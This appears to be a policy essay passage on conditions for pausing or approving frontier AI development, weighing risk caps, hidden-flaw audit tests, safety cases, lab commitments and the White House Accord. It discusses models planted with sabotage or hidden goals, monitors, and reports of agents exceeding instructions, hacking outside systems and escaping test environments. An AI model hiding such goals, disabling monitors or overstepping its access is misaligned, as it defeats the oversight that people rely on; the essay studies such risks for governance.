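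The Statement's standard is easier to meet because scientists often agree about things they can't prove. Requiring public support also partly answers the complaint that nobody asked the public. But before applying the standard, a government would have to decide which scientists count, how many must agree and how to measure public support. Scientists who share a mistaken assumption could also agree on a wrong conclusion. If Irving is right that the main disputes will last until it is too late to change course, this standard would in practice prevent building for a long time.

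Governments let companies build most software until somebody shows it is dangerous, which works when people can repair the damage. A faulty spreadsheet program harms some customers, and the company fixes it. With a superintelligence, the first convincing demonstration of danger might be the loss of control itself. Requiring critics to establish danger with 95% confidence would also let developers go ahead at a 90% risk, even though going ahead at that risk is worth −350 in the table.

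None of the three standards is complete. The Statement's standard seems the most defensible for superintelligence, because evidence could satisfy it and it applies before a disaster happens. For weaker systems, whose failures people can survive and correct, requiring broad consensus before each release would be excessive.

### The parts of a usable condition

A condition is usable if two people who disagree about AI can both tell whether a developer has met it. It therefore has to specify the evidence, the threshold, who judges, what happens if the developer doesn't meet it, and how a halt ends. The example below uses illustrative figures and covers a developer's move from its current best model to a stronger one.

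| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Training any model that the regulator expects to be more capable than the company's best approved one |
| Evidence | Outsiders give the company's auditors 120 test models, after secretly training 60 of them to sabotage safety work or pursue a hidden goal |
| Threshold | The auditors identify all 60 and wrongly accuse no more than six of the others |
| Who judges | Five assessors, whom the regulator chooses and pays from a levy on all developers; four must agree |
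| On failure | Within 24 hours, the company stops training stronger models and stops using its newest model for AI research |
| How the halt ends | The company publishes a research plan, puts half of the freed computing power into it, and may try again with new test models after 90 days, at most twice a year |

Finding 60 hidden flaws out of 60 would make the regulator about 95% confident that the auditors miss fewer than 5% of such flaws. Without a limit on false reports, auditors could pass by reporting flaws in every model. The limit on new attempts makes it harder to pass by luck. A team that misses 5% of flaws has about a 5% chance of finding all 60 in one attempt, but a 38% chance of doing so at least once in ten.

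The test in this example could miss a real flaw that is unlike the ones outsiders know how to plant. A stronger model may also be better at hiding a flaw. The outsiders would have to invent new kinds of flaw for each generation of models, and a pass would justify only the next step, not building a superintelligence.

Warning signs can appear between scheduled tests, so a company also needs stopping conditions that apply at any moment, such as a model getting out of its test environment or disabling its monitor. Any of these events should stop the work automatically, because a committee may take days to meet.

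#### Red lights and green lights

Restarting can be harder to arrange than stopping. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. An international body could enforce a red light without knowing much about how anyone's AI works, but to give a green light it would probably have to examine algorithms that companies and governments want to keep secret.

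Carlsmith considers starting with a halt and working out the approvals later, but warns that people may need the approvals quite soon if the halt is leaky or short. Before the halt begins, a treaty could at least name the approving body and specify what it may inspect.

### A cap on monthly risk

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, suggests that outside assessors could enforce a maximum level of risk. For example, companies could be required to incur "less than 1% existential risk per month".

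The rule is attractive because it limits the danger itself and lets companies find the best way to reduce it. Lifland and colleagues point out that companies would have a reason to agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because that would lower the risk for each of them. Companies could also advance quickly whenever they had strong evidence that doing so was safe.

As a target, though, 1% a month is very loose. A company that used its whole allowance would run an 11% risk over a year. If five companies did so for three years, and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 84%. Keeping that total below 5% would require a cap of about 0.03% per company per month. Lifland and colleagues offer the 1% only as an illustration. Anyone setting a real cap should start from the total risk that people will accept and divide it among the companies.

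Nobody can measure such small risks either. Showing with 95% confidence that the monthly risk is below 1% would take 300 months, or 25 years, of safe operation, and the models would have changed many times by then. Assessors would therefore have to rely on judgement, which Lifland and colleagues accept makes the rule vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. They call the rule their best guess at the ideal system but say it needs more preparation than their other proposals. In Gan's model, no company could stay under a risk ceiling if safety research were too unproductive.

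Their simpler proposals limit things that an auditor can count. One would make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that research, so that they couldn't pass off other work as safety research. These limits are cruder than a 1% risk cap, because a company could meet them and still build something dangerous. But two auditors would probably agree on whether a company had met them, while they might disagree on whether it had stayed under the risk cap.

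### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is harder to argue rigorously about AI than about aircraft.

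Requiring a company to document its safety evidence makes the evidence clearer but doesn't set the threshold for going ahead. A company can write a long, honest document about a system that remains dangerous, so a rule also has to specify what the company must show.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) goes further and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with a stamp of approval. Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Even if a company correctly decides not to release a model, somebody might steal it.

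These are strong objections to making safety cases the only condition, but weaker ones to requiring them at all, since a regulator could reject every case that relies on guesswork. Westover answers that a regulator under pressure won't do that. While researchers develop a science of risk assessment, Westover would prefer blunt limits, such as a ban on using any AI model for AI research until six months after its developers made it.

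### What OpenAI has committed to

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against the danger of unauthorised behaviour.

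OpenAI resumed on October 1, after a pause that led to safeguards specific enough for an outsider to test. It cuts off internet access during training, and now stops a job automatically if monitoring finds that a model has got online anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

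However, OpenAI was the only judge of its own confidence, and nobody outside the company could tell in advance what would end the pause. One reason to want another judge is a New York Times report, cited by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

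In late November OpenAI proposed limits for every developer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going on. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. It suggests partly using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to judge whether the model has reached a threshold.

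This puts the steps in the right order, because developers would have to produce the evidence before building the next system. But OpenAI doesn't specify the first threshold or what counts as passing the check. Perplexity could help determine when a check is due, but it can't show whether the model would pass, because a model that predicts text extremely well may be obedient or dangerous.

### What Anthropic has committed to

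Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He commits Anthropic to a clear action but doesn't specify what evidence would change its mind, what threshold that evidence would have to meet, or any judge other than Anthropic. A company whose income depends on building AI will find it hard to conclude that it can't do so safely. Amodei could make the promise much stronger by listing a few results that would count as reasons to stop, such as Anthropic's auditors still failing a hidden-flaw test after two years of work.

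His proposals for legislation are better specified. He wants laws that would require:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally
- mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license
- embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees
- a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones
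- limits on the pace of frontier AI, so that developers can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security

The government could block training as well as release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. He doubts that anyone could use it without making contested judgements, and whoever is in office would indeed decide what counts as "unacceptable". The waiting period is the easiest of the five to enforce, because an auditor only needs to check dates in the company's records, though somebody must still define "significantly stronger".

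Amodei would also keep companies liable for the harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. That must be right for the worst outcomes, because human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

Anthropic has already taken some of these steps voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will extend the delay if necessary.

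Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The announcement of the delay gave no measure of that standard, so outsiders can't check in January whether Anthropic has met it. They can't easily check the delay either. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes audited reports of how much of a company's computing power goes to each kind of work, which would be a better safeguard than relying on a whistleblower.

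### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers of checks as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

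The Accord is therefore mostly about who does the checking. Neither report mentions a result that would require a company to stop, or a penalty for ignoring one. An auditor could find a serious danger and tell the board, and the company could still continue. The Accord does leave room for future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start". Its layers of checks would be useful if a law specified which results require a company to stop and what happens if it doesn't.

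### Judging a measure by its effect

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project modeled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

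The group has made similar estimates for other measures. The last column is an invented example in which the risk starts at 50% and halves with each year gained.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | 49.7% |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | 48.7% |
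| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months | Full automation of AI research | 44.5% |
| Capping AI capabilities research at 15% of computing power | 1 year | Very rapid self-improvement of AI | 25% |

The estimates are very uncertain and come from the model of one group, which favours the cap in the last row. But differences this large would probably remain even if the estimates were substantially wrong.

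Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei describes what Anthropic gives up by delaying and Lifland describes how the delay affects when danger arrives. A company's willingness to make sacrifices for a safety measure is good evidence that it is sincere, but it doesn't show that the measure makes anyone safer. A regulator who rewarded companies for the length of their pauses would get long pauses that change little.

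But Anthropic mainly wanted the six weeks to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve alignment. If it uses the time to make the weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Anthropic could show that security had improved by hiring outsiders to attack its systems before and after the delay and publishing how far they got.

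### How conditions fail

Some conditions can never change a decision, because no finding would meet them. Nobody could ever build under a demand for absolute proof, and a developer that promises to stop "if it becomes unsafe" may never do so. To check for this, we can ask a developer whether last year's worst incident, in which agents broke into another company, would have triggered its condition. If not, the developer should describe a realistic result that would.

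Developers may also move a threshold when they reach it. A company that promised to halt at a certain capability may decide, once it has built the model, that the old definition was too cautious. A response short of a halt doesn't always break a promise. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI required stronger safeguards for release when it decided that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The test is whether the company does what it had promised before it knew the result. Warning signs include a new version of the rules shortly before a release, and changes that only ever loosen them. To stop a company from moving a threshold that its model has already reached, a regulator can keep the original text and apply any change only to later models.

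Another failure is letting companies choose their own assessors. If a developer can hire any of five firms, the most lenient has the best chance of getting the work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors and sets rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Those rules help, and these groups may be entirely honest, but an assessor that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. It is a bad sign if a company can end an assessment early or approve the report before publication, or if no assessor has ever recommended a halt.

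A halt can also fail because nobody planned how to use the time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. Amodei says he objected to a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about aligning agents. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Before any halt begins, a regulator should be able to name the experiments, the people who will run them and the results that would count as progress. The plan should bring in other researchers or change the work being done.

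### Do strict standards hand the lead to the careless?

Developers who accept a strict condition may fall behind those who don't, and careless developers might then build the first superintelligence. Employees of the leading companies describe this pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

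The objection is strongest against a promise that binds only one company. A law would also bind that company's domestic competitors, so they couldn't gain by ignoring it. It wouldn't bind foreign rivals, and whether domestic action is enough depends on how long the necessary research takes. But Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. For this reason, Westover thinks the American lead of several months is larger than it looks.

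Carlsmith replies more bluntly that anyone who admits humanity might survive only by holding AI back, but still refuses to prepare for that, in effect has a plan "to die" if restraint proves necessary. He wants people at least to develop the ability to stop, in case stronger evidence of danger appears. He also recognizes that restraint can let authoritarian governments gain ground or concentrate power in a few hands. It becomes harder to maintain as algorithms improve, because any computers outside an agreement can then do more.

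A condition can allow for careless rivals without becoming meaningless. In the example above, the regulator might accept auditors who miss up to 10% of flaws instead of 5%, given good evidence that a foreign rival is within six months of building a more dangerous system and has refused a matching limit. The regulator should make that decision, not the developers.
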